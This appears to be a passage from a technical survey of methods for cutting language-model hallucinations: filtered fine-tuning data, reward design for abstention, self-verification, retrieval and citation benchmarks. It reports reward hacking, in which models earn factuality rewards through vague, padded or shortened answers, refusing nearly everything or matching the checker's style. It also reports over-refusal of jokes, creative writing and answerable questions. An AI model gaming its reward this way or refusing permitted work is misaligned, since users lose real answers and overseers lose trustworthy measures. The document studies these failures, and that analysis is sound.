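3. The base model answers each question twice, without seeing the claim.
4. GPT-5 mini marks each of the ten answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or unrelated to it.
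5. The claim stays if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the human answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Requiring support from two questions guards against a question that gives the answer away. Allowing some contradictions makes up for vague questions that have several correct answers.

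One human answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is its share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the method removed the claim even though it was true. The method can also misjudge what a model knows. For the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but the method removed the claim because the model also named a wrong city in response to three of the questions.

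Recall Rewrite kept 79.4% of the claims that needed factual knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. Seven of those refusals replaced answers it had removed nothing from, including the answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza.

### Fewer false claims, and fewer true ones

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on each version of the data and had it write biographies of 500 people. The numbers of unsupported claims below can be calculated from the other columns.

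| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

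FLAME did not help here. Lin and colleagues originally reported a rise from 44.7% to 49.5% with Llama 2 70B, a much larger model.

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but UNITcut is the better choice for many uses because it removed almost a third of the false claims and practically none of the true ones. Switching from UNITcut to Recall Rewrite avoids about 4,100 more false claims but loses about 2,500 true ones. The switch is worthwhile if a false claim does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good, which is likely in medicine but less likely in brainstorming.

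The differences were smaller on a second test covering 500 subjects, from computing to geography. The supported share rose from 76.6% with the original answers to 81.2% with UNITcut and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite, which refused 55 times.

### How refusals inflate FActScore

FActScore is the average share of supported claims per answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues, who defined it in *FActScore* (2023), averaged over only the prompts that a model answers, and warned that a model could raise its score by abstaining often. Becker and colleagues instead count each refusal as an answer with 100% of its claims supported. This strengthens the effect, since a model that refused everything would score 100.

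Of Recall Rewrite's 76.4 points, 50.4 come from its 252 refusals. The other 26 come from the 248 biographies it wrote, which average about 52%. The equivalent average under standard fine-tuning is about 34%, so excluding refusals shrinks the gain from 42 points to 19.

Even this smaller gain comes from comparing different groups of people, because the Recall Rewrite model mostly refused to write about the obscure ones. On the 248 people whom both models wrote about, the standard model averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones per biography, and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 and 8.0. For these people, 49% of the standard model's claims were supported, compared with 56% of the Recall Rewrite model's. Of the 20-point rise from 36.0% to 56.2%, about 12 points come from declining to write about people who are harder to write about, and about 8 from better answers about the rest.

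Most of the refusals to write about people were justified. The Recall Rewrite model refused to write about 252 people. The standard model wrote about 248 of them, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer. The refusals were less accurate on the varied subjects. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although all 21 of the standard model's claims about it were true. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Its training data had included a refusal to tell a joke.

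### Changing only the share of known claims

The four methods change several things at once, including the length of the examples and the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment in which every training set had the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They varied only which factual claims the ordinary answers kept.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share supported |
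|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The three models saw the same number of refusals in training, yet one refused 214 times and another 4 times. Kang's trivia experiment suggests that a model can learn to refuse unfamiliar questions only if unfamiliar examples consistently come with refusals. Ordinary answers full of unknown facts break that pattern, which may explain the difference. Almost all the improvement came between the 50% known and 100% known training sets, so removing only some of the unknown facts may help little. The three-model comparison used a single base model, and the number of claims per training answer still varied, from 16.5 in the fully known set to 12.6 in the fully unknown one.

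Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage also depends on showing the model enough refusals. When the researchers cut the refusal examples from 302 to 100 and left the filtering rule unchanged, its supported share on biographies dropped to 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's, and the model's refusals fell to 66.

The main result held for a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised the share of claims in biographies that were supported from 37.3% to 47.3%, but refusals rose from 3 to 120 and the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

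Processing the whole dataset cost $44 in GPT-5 mini fees. At that rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700, plus the cost of running the base model. Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive for large training sets, but for a large developer, the needless refusals seem a bigger obstacle than the price.

### When the model speaks

Recall Rewrite gives the model no new facts, and it roughly halves the number of true claims a reader gets. It mainly changes when the model makes a claim. The same is largely true of ordinary fine-tuning. In the 2024 experiments, no training set of a single type brought accuracy above 3.2% on test questions that the base model could not answer correctly. A model can memorise the new facts in its training examples, but this does not teach it other facts it lacks.

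Fine-tuning affects how well a model recalls facts already stored in its weights. Training on half-remembered examples improves recall, while interference from new facts worsens it. This matters more in strong models, since Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on their test to failures of recall. Recall Rewrite would classify many of these stored facts as unknown and remove them from the examples.

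A model can be cautious without losing as much information as it does with Recall Rewrite. Alibaba's finished version of Qwen 3 4B refused 243 of the 500 biographies, nearly as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made more than twice as many supported claims in the rest (6,100). Alibaba used far more data and further stages of training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. OLMo's developers published their model after each stage, which makes the effect of the later stages clearer. After supervised fine-tuning, 30.7% of its claims in biographies were supported. After training on preferences between answers and then reinforcement learning, 51.8% were supported, with 229 refusals and slightly more supported claims than before.

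## Training a model to say it does not know

In supervised fine-tuning, someone must decide beforehand which questions a model should decline. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead scores the model's own attempts, so whether the model learns to abstain depends on the scoring rule. Some rules lead it to abstain on half of all questions, and others on none.

### When a guess pays

The scoring used to compare models A and B, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for an error (now written *L*), also gives a rule for single questions. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

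- average score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only when this average is positive, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Kalai and colleagues call *L*/(1 + *L*) the correctness threshold, *t*.

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. If a model has 60% confidence in its figure for coke, answering gains 0.6 points on average from being right and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points from being wrong. The expected score is −0.6, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is 50% and the model should answer.

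When *L* is 0, the average score is *p*, which cannot be negative, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. It is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Plain accuracy and most benchmarks work this way.

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers helps, but it doesn't make the model abstain often enough. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to 4,326 questions from SimpleQA and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1, knowing the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, the score for declining every question.

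### How a score changes behaviour

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of RL, has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose a model attempts the coke question ten times, getting it right three times, getting it wrong five times and abstaining twice. With a penalty of 1, the average score is −0.2. Abstentions score 0, which is above average, so training makes the model more likely to abstain. If five attempts were right and three wrong, the average would be +0.2 and training would discourage abstention. The switch happens when right and wrong answers are equally common, which is the 50% threshold again, but the model never has to state a probability. Right answers score highest in both cases, so training also makes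 them more likely.

Most RL for reasoning uses a reward with only two values, one for right answers and one for everything else, so an abstention scores the same as an error. If a group of attempts contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If even one attempt is right, the abstentions score below the group's average.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two rewards by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and testing them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives Llama's averages when it answered without documents. R-Tuning, one of the alternatives, puts each training question to the model 256 times, changes the target answer to "I don't know" for questions the model never gets right, and then uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

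| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised, correct answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With the three-way reward, the model gives about 6 fewer correct answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than with the two-way reward. R-Tuning abstains almost as often as three-way RL but gets fewer questions right and more wrong, so the advantage of RL here is that the model is better at declining questions it would otherwise get wrong. After three-way training, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

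The paper's headline result is for Llama answering CRAG questions with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the original model had never got right in 256 attempts. This didn't help, and they suggest that the list of these questions goes out of date as training changes what the model can answer. GRPO avoids the problem by drawing new attempts from the current model.

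### Choosing the score for abstaining

Wei and colleagues then varied the score for abstaining, keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and concluded that zero was best. But raising the score for abstaining to 0.5 moves the threshold to 75%, just as setting *L* to 3 does, and lowering it to −0.5 moves the threshold to 25%. The last two columns below show the published results for Llama on CRAG with documents, rescored with penalties of 1 and 3.

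| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score, *L* = 1 | Net score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Zero scores best only because the paper's measure subtracts one point per error. If an error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the more cautious model is the only one of the three that does better than never answering. A developer who trains one model for both quizzes and drug doses has to choose one threshold, unless the model can adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt.

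### Rewarding long answers

A three-way score suits questions with one short answer. For a longer text, such as a biography that may contain thirty claims, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole text a single score of 1 or 0.

The researchers took prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's models and kept those that called for checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google for each prompt, using an existing answer as the query, and stored up to ten web pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages for each new answer, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the answer against them for contradictions. Any contradiction reduced the reward to 0, while an answer with none, including "I don't know", earned 1.

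An all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit than partial credit, though it seems harsh on an answer with one mistake in thirty claims. If two of ten claims are false, a reward based on the share of true claims gives 0.8. Adding ten obvious truths raises it to 0.9 while both falsehoods remain. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the answer scores 0 either way, and the model has to correct or remove the false claims to get any reward. Checking the whole answer at once is also two to four times faster than checking claim by claim.

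The reward has a gap, since a false claim that the stored pages do not mention contradicts nothing and costs nothing. Even so, errors fell sharply when the researchers checked whether evidence supported the claims. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the shares of correct short answers calculated from the other published figures:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies: unsupported claims | 76.2% | 45.8% |
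| PopQA: wrong answers | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| PopQA: correct answers | 20% | 18% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions): wrong answers | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| GPQA: correct answers | 49% | 44% |
| Average of ten tests of other skills | 61.6 | 62.2 |

The paper's summary reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer" incorrect answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

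The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This is a much better tradeoff than Recall Rewrite's, which roughly halved the number of correct claims. The model also retained its knowledge. When the prompt required a best guess, its accuracy on PopQA was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

The smaller Qwen3-4B improved similarly. The share of unsupported claims in its long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7% on average. Its score for other skills, including mathematics, coding and following instructions, slipped from 58.7 to 58.2. These skills held up partly because the researchers stopped training if the score on any of the tests fell by more than 10%.

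### Earning the reward without knowing more

A model can earn any reward for factuality without learning facts or getting better at judging what it knows, most simply by saying less. Chen and colleagues found that a weak penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities led to brief, uninformative answers, which contradict nothing. Tripling the penalty's weight prevented this. They used the weaker setting for the 8-billion-parameter model in the table above, so a safe value probably has to be found for each model.

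A model can also make fewer errors by being vague. "Coke gives off a great deal of heat" is true but useless to anyone who needs the figure. A model trained on the share of supported claims, a measure called VeriScore, drifted towards general statements like this and also added true but irrelevant facts. Its unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, nearly as low as with the all-or-nothing reward (37.5%). But its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the helpfulness of answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward.

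Chen and colleagues tried three ways to fix the partial-credit approach. They first turned VeriScore into a pass/fail score with a 50% threshold, but it was still sensitive to style. Counting only contradicted claims as errors encouraged the model to make less relevant statements. When the checker rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in the style that the checker scored higher.

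Rewarding general quality alone does not fix factual errors. When the reward was a judge model's overall rating, the share of unsupported claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points on a 10-point scale.

The crudest tactic a model can learn is to refuse every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that graded answers in TruthRL with a simple rule, the trained Llama abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got none right. This is probably because a rigid rule marks a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs from the reference, so abstaining earns more reward than trying to answer.

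The countermeasures that worked best were an all-or-nothing score, a strong enough constraint to keep the model close to the original, and a reliable grader. Even with these, error rates alone can mislead, because a model can make fewer errors by giving shorter or vaguer answers or by declining more questions. Counting the true claims that remain shows whether shorter answers have lost correct information, and a separate test of helpfulness detects vagueness. Asking the model for its best guess on the questions it declined shows how many it could have answered correctly.

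### Rewarding stated confidence

A model could instead answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B to give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

- reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, and 0.20 if it states 100%. A model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, earns *p*² on average, so it also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

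Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, would reward a model for being deliberately wrong. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. When it is added to the reward for correctness, a model that is 60% sure of its answer and says so scores about −0.07 on average. The same model would score exactly 0 by answering "a bicycle" with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that the Brier version does not have this problem.

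In one experiment, researchers trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two passages, and removed one or both of the necessary passages from many examples. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary RL. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary RL.

The confidence reward therefore loses almost no coverage, but it doesn't reduce wrong answers either. It gives deployers a confidence score they can use to filter answers. One product could hide answers below 50% confidence and another those below 90%, without retraining the model. But the score is only a rough guide to whether an individual answer is right. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, the model was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a strict cutoff would hide many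 correct answers.

### Teaching a model to question its own answer

A model can also learn to test an answer before deciding whether to give it. VeriFY, the method in Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), *Do I Really Know?*, uses supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of such tests. Each example has five stages:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A stronger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a related question that probes the answer, such as a rephrasing or something the answer would imply.
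3. The first model answers the related question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. The example then ends with the answer if they do and an abstention if they don't.

After training, the model writes out all the stages by itself before replying.

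A training example that shows a model catching its own mistake must contain the mistake. Fine-tuning normally makes every word of an example more likely, so it would also train the model to state the falsehood. VeriFY leaves the false stages of each example out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, but keeps them in the text as context. The model therefore learns how to respond to a wrong answer without learning to produce it. A stricter version leaves everything up to and including the last false stage out of the loss.

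Altinisik and colleagues summarise their results as a 9.7–53.3% reduction in hallucination and a 0.4–5.7% reduction in recall, the share of questions the original model got right that the trained model still answers. Their detailed results for eight models on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, do not match either range. With the stricter version, wrong answers fell by 34–76% and recall by 5.7–15.0%. The share of all questions answered correctly fell less, by 1.1 to 6.0 percentage points, because the trained models also got some questions right that the originals had missed.

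Leaving out the false stages reduced errors in three of the eight models, though it should have done so in all of them if training on mistakes teaches models to repeat them. The other five gave fewer wrong answers when trained on everything, but also fewer correct ones, because they abstained more. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, got 49.3% right and 13.2% wrong when trained on everything, and 55.5% right and 19.6% wrong when the false stages were left out. With a penalty of 3 per error, the version trained on everything is better.

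The examples also have to come from the model being trained. When Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on examples generated by Gemma 2 9B, it answered almost every question, and only 69.2% of its answers were right, compared with 67.6% before training. This fits Kang's finding that "I don't know" examples must match the gaps in that model's knowledge.

### When reinforcement learning removes refusals

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make a model less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0, so a wrong guess scored no worse than a refusal. They then gave the models problems with no answer. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of one such set before training and 8% afterwards.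 In some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80%.

One problem was to find the number someone had erased from a list of consecutive integers, but it left out the list's first number. A model trained in the standard way assumed the list had 18 numbers, worked through the algebra and answered 37.

To restore refusals, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unsolvable, mostly by removing a necessary detail or making it vague. These unsolvable problems replaced 10% of the training problems, and the model earned the point on them only by answering "I don't know". Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly changed until unsolvable problems made up 30% of the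 mix. Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty training data, because a manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's edits had not produced a properly unanswerable problem.

The same Qwen model also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9%. However, the set contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

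Among more recent models, the effect of reasoning on abstention varies. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with thinking switched on than off, while DeepSeek's models abstained less. This suggests that training a model to reason need not make it guess recklessly, though the comparison doesn't test RL itself, because both modes come from models that have already been through extensive training.

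### Invented artworks and obscure ones

Fan and colleagues based their comparison on 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. For art and research, they wrote matching questions about invented items and real but obscure ones. One asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte. The obscure research papers had fewer than 50 citations each.

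The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training data, while an obscure real one appears just enough to make an answer seem possible. The guessing rule also fits this pattern. No gallery is a correct answer for a nonexistent artwork, but a guess about a real one might be right, and ordinary accuracy scoring makes even a slim chance worth taking.

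A developer who tests abstention only with made-up people and papers will therefore overestimate how cautious a model is. The unsolvable mathematics problems and the question about aliens have a similar weakness because they have no correct answer. The hardest CRAG questions, which almost none of Wei's models could answer even with documents, are a better test because they do have answers. Llama trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the version trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong.

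## Retrieval: answering from documents

A model that abstains on the coke question avoids an error, but the reader still doesn't have the number. Retrieval can supply it by giving the model an energy agency's table before it answers. The model's memory then matters less, and the accuracy of the answer depends on a series of smaller steps, most of which the reader doesn't see.

### From question to citation

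*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates most of these steps, which makes it easier to see where each can fail. The system uses Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model from several of the fine-tuning experiments, for most of its steps.

The system first decides whether to search. The model drafts an answer from memory, splits it into atomic claims, checks them against any conditions in the question, such as a range of dates, and rates its confidence. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the user gets the draft without a search. On a set of general questions, the system skipped the search 20% of the time. Skipping avoids delay on requests that need no documents, such as creative writing. The danger is that the model may be confident in a wrong answer, such as 28.0. It then never opens the table,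 and the user gets a normal-looking answer without a source.

In many products, the model also writes the search query. A poor query can fail obviously, as when "coke energy content" returns the calories in a soft drink. A query that leaves out "short ton" is more dangerous. It may lead to a table of values per metric ton, where the figure for coke would be about 27.3, which looks just as plausible to the reader as the correct figure of 24.8 per short ton.

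Next, the search engine ranks the results, mainly by how well each page matches the query. A page can match well and still be outdated or unreliable, so Haque's system identifies the subject of the question and searches trusted archives first, such as medical or legal databases. It searches the open web only if those return nothing usable. When ranking fails, the answer may cite a forum post or an old edition of a guideline. This is one of the easier failures to notice if the product shows its sources.

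The system then selects which text to pass on. The same Llama model, instructed to act as a grader, compares each document with the question and discards those that seem irrelevant or contradictory. Many systems also cut long pages into passages and keep only the closest matches. This can separate a table from the heading that gives its units, or drop the footnote that limits a figure to one year, so that the answer cites the right source for a wrong number.

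A model can answer wrongly even when it has the right text. In the Active Reading experiments, Llama 3.1 8B failed on about a third of the questions when given the right Wikipedia page. Haque's system sometimes confused the rows and columns of tables. A reader can discover such a mistake only by opening the table and finding the right row.

Finally, a citation has to connect each claim to the text that supports it. Haque's system splits the new answer into claims and scores them against the documents it kept. If the score is too low, the system tries the next group of sources, and if those fail too, it returns an apology instead of an answer. Without a check like this, a model can attach a genuine link to a claim that the linked page doesn't support, which may make the reader more confident in an error.

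The search service can also fail. During Haque's tests, the system used up its search quota, and 64 of 150 questions in one set produced no result. The success rate for that set excludes those questions. A company with paying users would have to decide whether to show an error message or fall back on the model's memory.

### Where documents beat memory

Haque and colleagues drew 650 questions from five benchmarks and had a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compare the system's answers with those Llama gave without retrieved documents.

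| Question set | Valid comparisons | Retrieval preferred | Tie | Memory preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA: who held a post between two dates | 86 | 84% | 12% | 5% |
| MMLU Global Facts: statistics | 50 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| FreshQA: current events and false premises | 150 | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 150 | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| HaluEval: general questions | 150 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

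Retrieval helped most with narrow questions about dates and numbers, which a small model is unlikely to have memorised. On general questions, the judge preferred the answer from memory one time in five. The judge's preference doesn't measure accuracy, since a longer or more detailed answer may win without being more correct. Retrieval would probably help a leading model less, since it stores far more facts than Llama 3.1 8B.

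The system lost 65 comparisons, some for more than one reason. It lost about 30 mainly because Llama could already answer well without the documents, so they added little. In about 14 losses, the system accepted a false premise, and in about 12 it gave a long, hedged answer where the judge preferred a plain "no". In about 9, related but irrelevant text led the model away from the question. About 5 involved figures for the wrong year or in the wrong units, and about 4 came from misread tables and lists.

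The final check did not remove all unsupported claims. In factual answers to the statistics questions, 33% of the claims had no support in the retrieved documents, compared with 14% to 21% in the other four sets. Haque and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the measurement, because these answers contain only two or three claims and a small difference in units or dates makes a claim count as unsupported. That is a fair point about rounding, but giving the 2015 figure to someone who asked for the 2010 one is a wrong answer.

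### False premises and thin evidence

In one FreshQA question, the user asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup. The system found pages about Argentina's victory in 2022, which was Messi's first title, and wrongly confirmed that he had won a second.

Search makes this mistake easy because it finds pages that match the words in the question. A question with a false premise usually contains something true, and the search returns documents about the true part. People seldom publish pages about things that did not happen, so there may be no document that contradicts the false part. To avoid the mistake, the model has to notice that the pages describe one title and the question assumes two. A reader who checks only that the citation leads to a real article about Messi will miss the error.

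Incomplete evidence causes a similar problem even when the question is sound. Suppose a user asks who ran a company in 1964, and the only biography in the results describes someone who joined its board in 1961 and retired as its chairman in 1970. The biography doesn't show who was in charge in 1964, but a model may name that person anyway. Haque's system made inferences like this on TimeQA, using other facts about a person's career to fill a gap in the record. Each detail around the answer may be accurate and properly cited, which makes the unsupported step hard to spot.

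Haque and colleagues suggest adding a check before retrieval that decides whether a question can be answered, but they did not test it. One weakness is that the model would have to rely on its memory at that point, and memory is least useful for recent events. A check after the first search could compare the question's premise with the documents.

A stricter check could also cause more needless refusals. Haque and colleagues count 116 of the system's 150 FreshQA responses as correct denials, but they say only 39% of the FreshQA questions, or about 58, have a false or unresolved premise. Such premises therefore can't explain about half of the denials, some of which may be refusals to answer good questions.

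Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to abstain when the search results are insufficient, which a better search engine cannot do. In the *TruthRL* experiments, rewarding abstention more than halved Llama's wrong answers when it had documents.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A retrieved document can also disagree with what the model has stored in its weights. If the model recalls 28.0 for coke and the agency's table gives 24.8, the model should follow the table. But if the model has correctly learned 24.8 from many sources and the search returns a web page with a typo, following the page would make the answer wrong.

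Whether to rely on the document or the model's memory depends on the fact and the source. For a price that changed last week or a clause in a private contract, the document is almost always the better guide, because the model's memory of it is outdated or missing. For a well-known fact, a single obscure page that contradicts the model deserves suspicion. A careful system would look for another source or tell the user that the sources conflict.

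The worst outcome is that the model gives the figure from memory but cites the table, so the reader sees 28.0 next to a link to a page that gives 24.8. Checking the answer against the document can catch this mismatch, but not an error in the document itself. Haque's final check has this limitation because it compares claims only with the documents the system retrieved.

Instructing a model to answer only from the documents makes errors easier to fix, though the documents can still be wrong. Someone can trace a wrong answer to a particular page and correct or remove that page, whereas an error in the model's weights is much harder to locate.

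### Asking for a source at every turn

The effect of search on stronger models is clearest in HalluHard. Fan and colleagues built this benchmark separately from their 350 short questions on abstention. It has 950 opening questions: 250 on law, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two replies, another model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

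The questions call for explanation as well as facts. One legal question, for example, is whether a witness may testify about the travel plans of a mechanic on trial for assault. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. The research papers and medical guidelines all date from 2023 or earlier, so the models could have seen them in pretraining.

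For law, research and medicine, a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist, if its details are wrong, or if it does not support the claim. An example on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* shows why the judge has to read the source. A user asks for a simple test of hallucination, and the model recommends SimpleQA and cites the correct paper. But the model wrongly adds that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

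For programming, the judge instead reads the whole response and marks it as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, import or function. A command to install "pandas-pro", which does not exist, would count.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three subjects and all 200 programming questions. They checked up to five claims per response, or at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Two of the models ran with and without web search:

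| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by just over a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The biggest improvements were in research and medicine, where both models did worst without search.

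A true claim fails if the model attributes it to the wrong source, so these rates do not mean that 30% or 38% of what the models wrote was false. A model without search has to remember both the fact and where it appeared, so some of the improvement comes from better citations rather than more accurate statements. The judge is also a model and sometimes makes mistakes, though it agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

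Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released several stronger ones. Newer models in the same family tended to do better in these tests. Without search, for example, the average rate was 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The best current models probably have lower rates, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact percentages.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

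For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted false references separately from claims that the cited source didn't support. With search, false references fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Unsupported claims fell less, to 29.5% for Opus and 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

The two failures overlap, because a source that doesn't exist usually can't support anything. Subtracting the rate of false references from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims whose source exists but doesn't support them.

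| Of every 100 claims about research | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reference | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Real reference, unsupported claim | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Real reference, supported claim | 16.0 | 70.4 | 24.7 | 47.4 |

Search halved the number of unsupported claims that Opus attached to real sources but hardly changed that number for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Nearly all of the latter's improvement came from having fewer false references.

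Searching for a paper's title usually exposes an invented reference in seconds, but finding out that a real paper does not support a claim means reading the relevant part of it. With search, 88% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's failed claims about research cited a real source, compared with 63% without it. The answers with search contained fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors would pass a quick check of the references.

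One cause is that a model may find a paper but be unable to read it. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. They may have had only a title, an abstract or a short extract, and filled in the methods and results from memory or by guessing. Better tools for opening documents would help, even with the same model.

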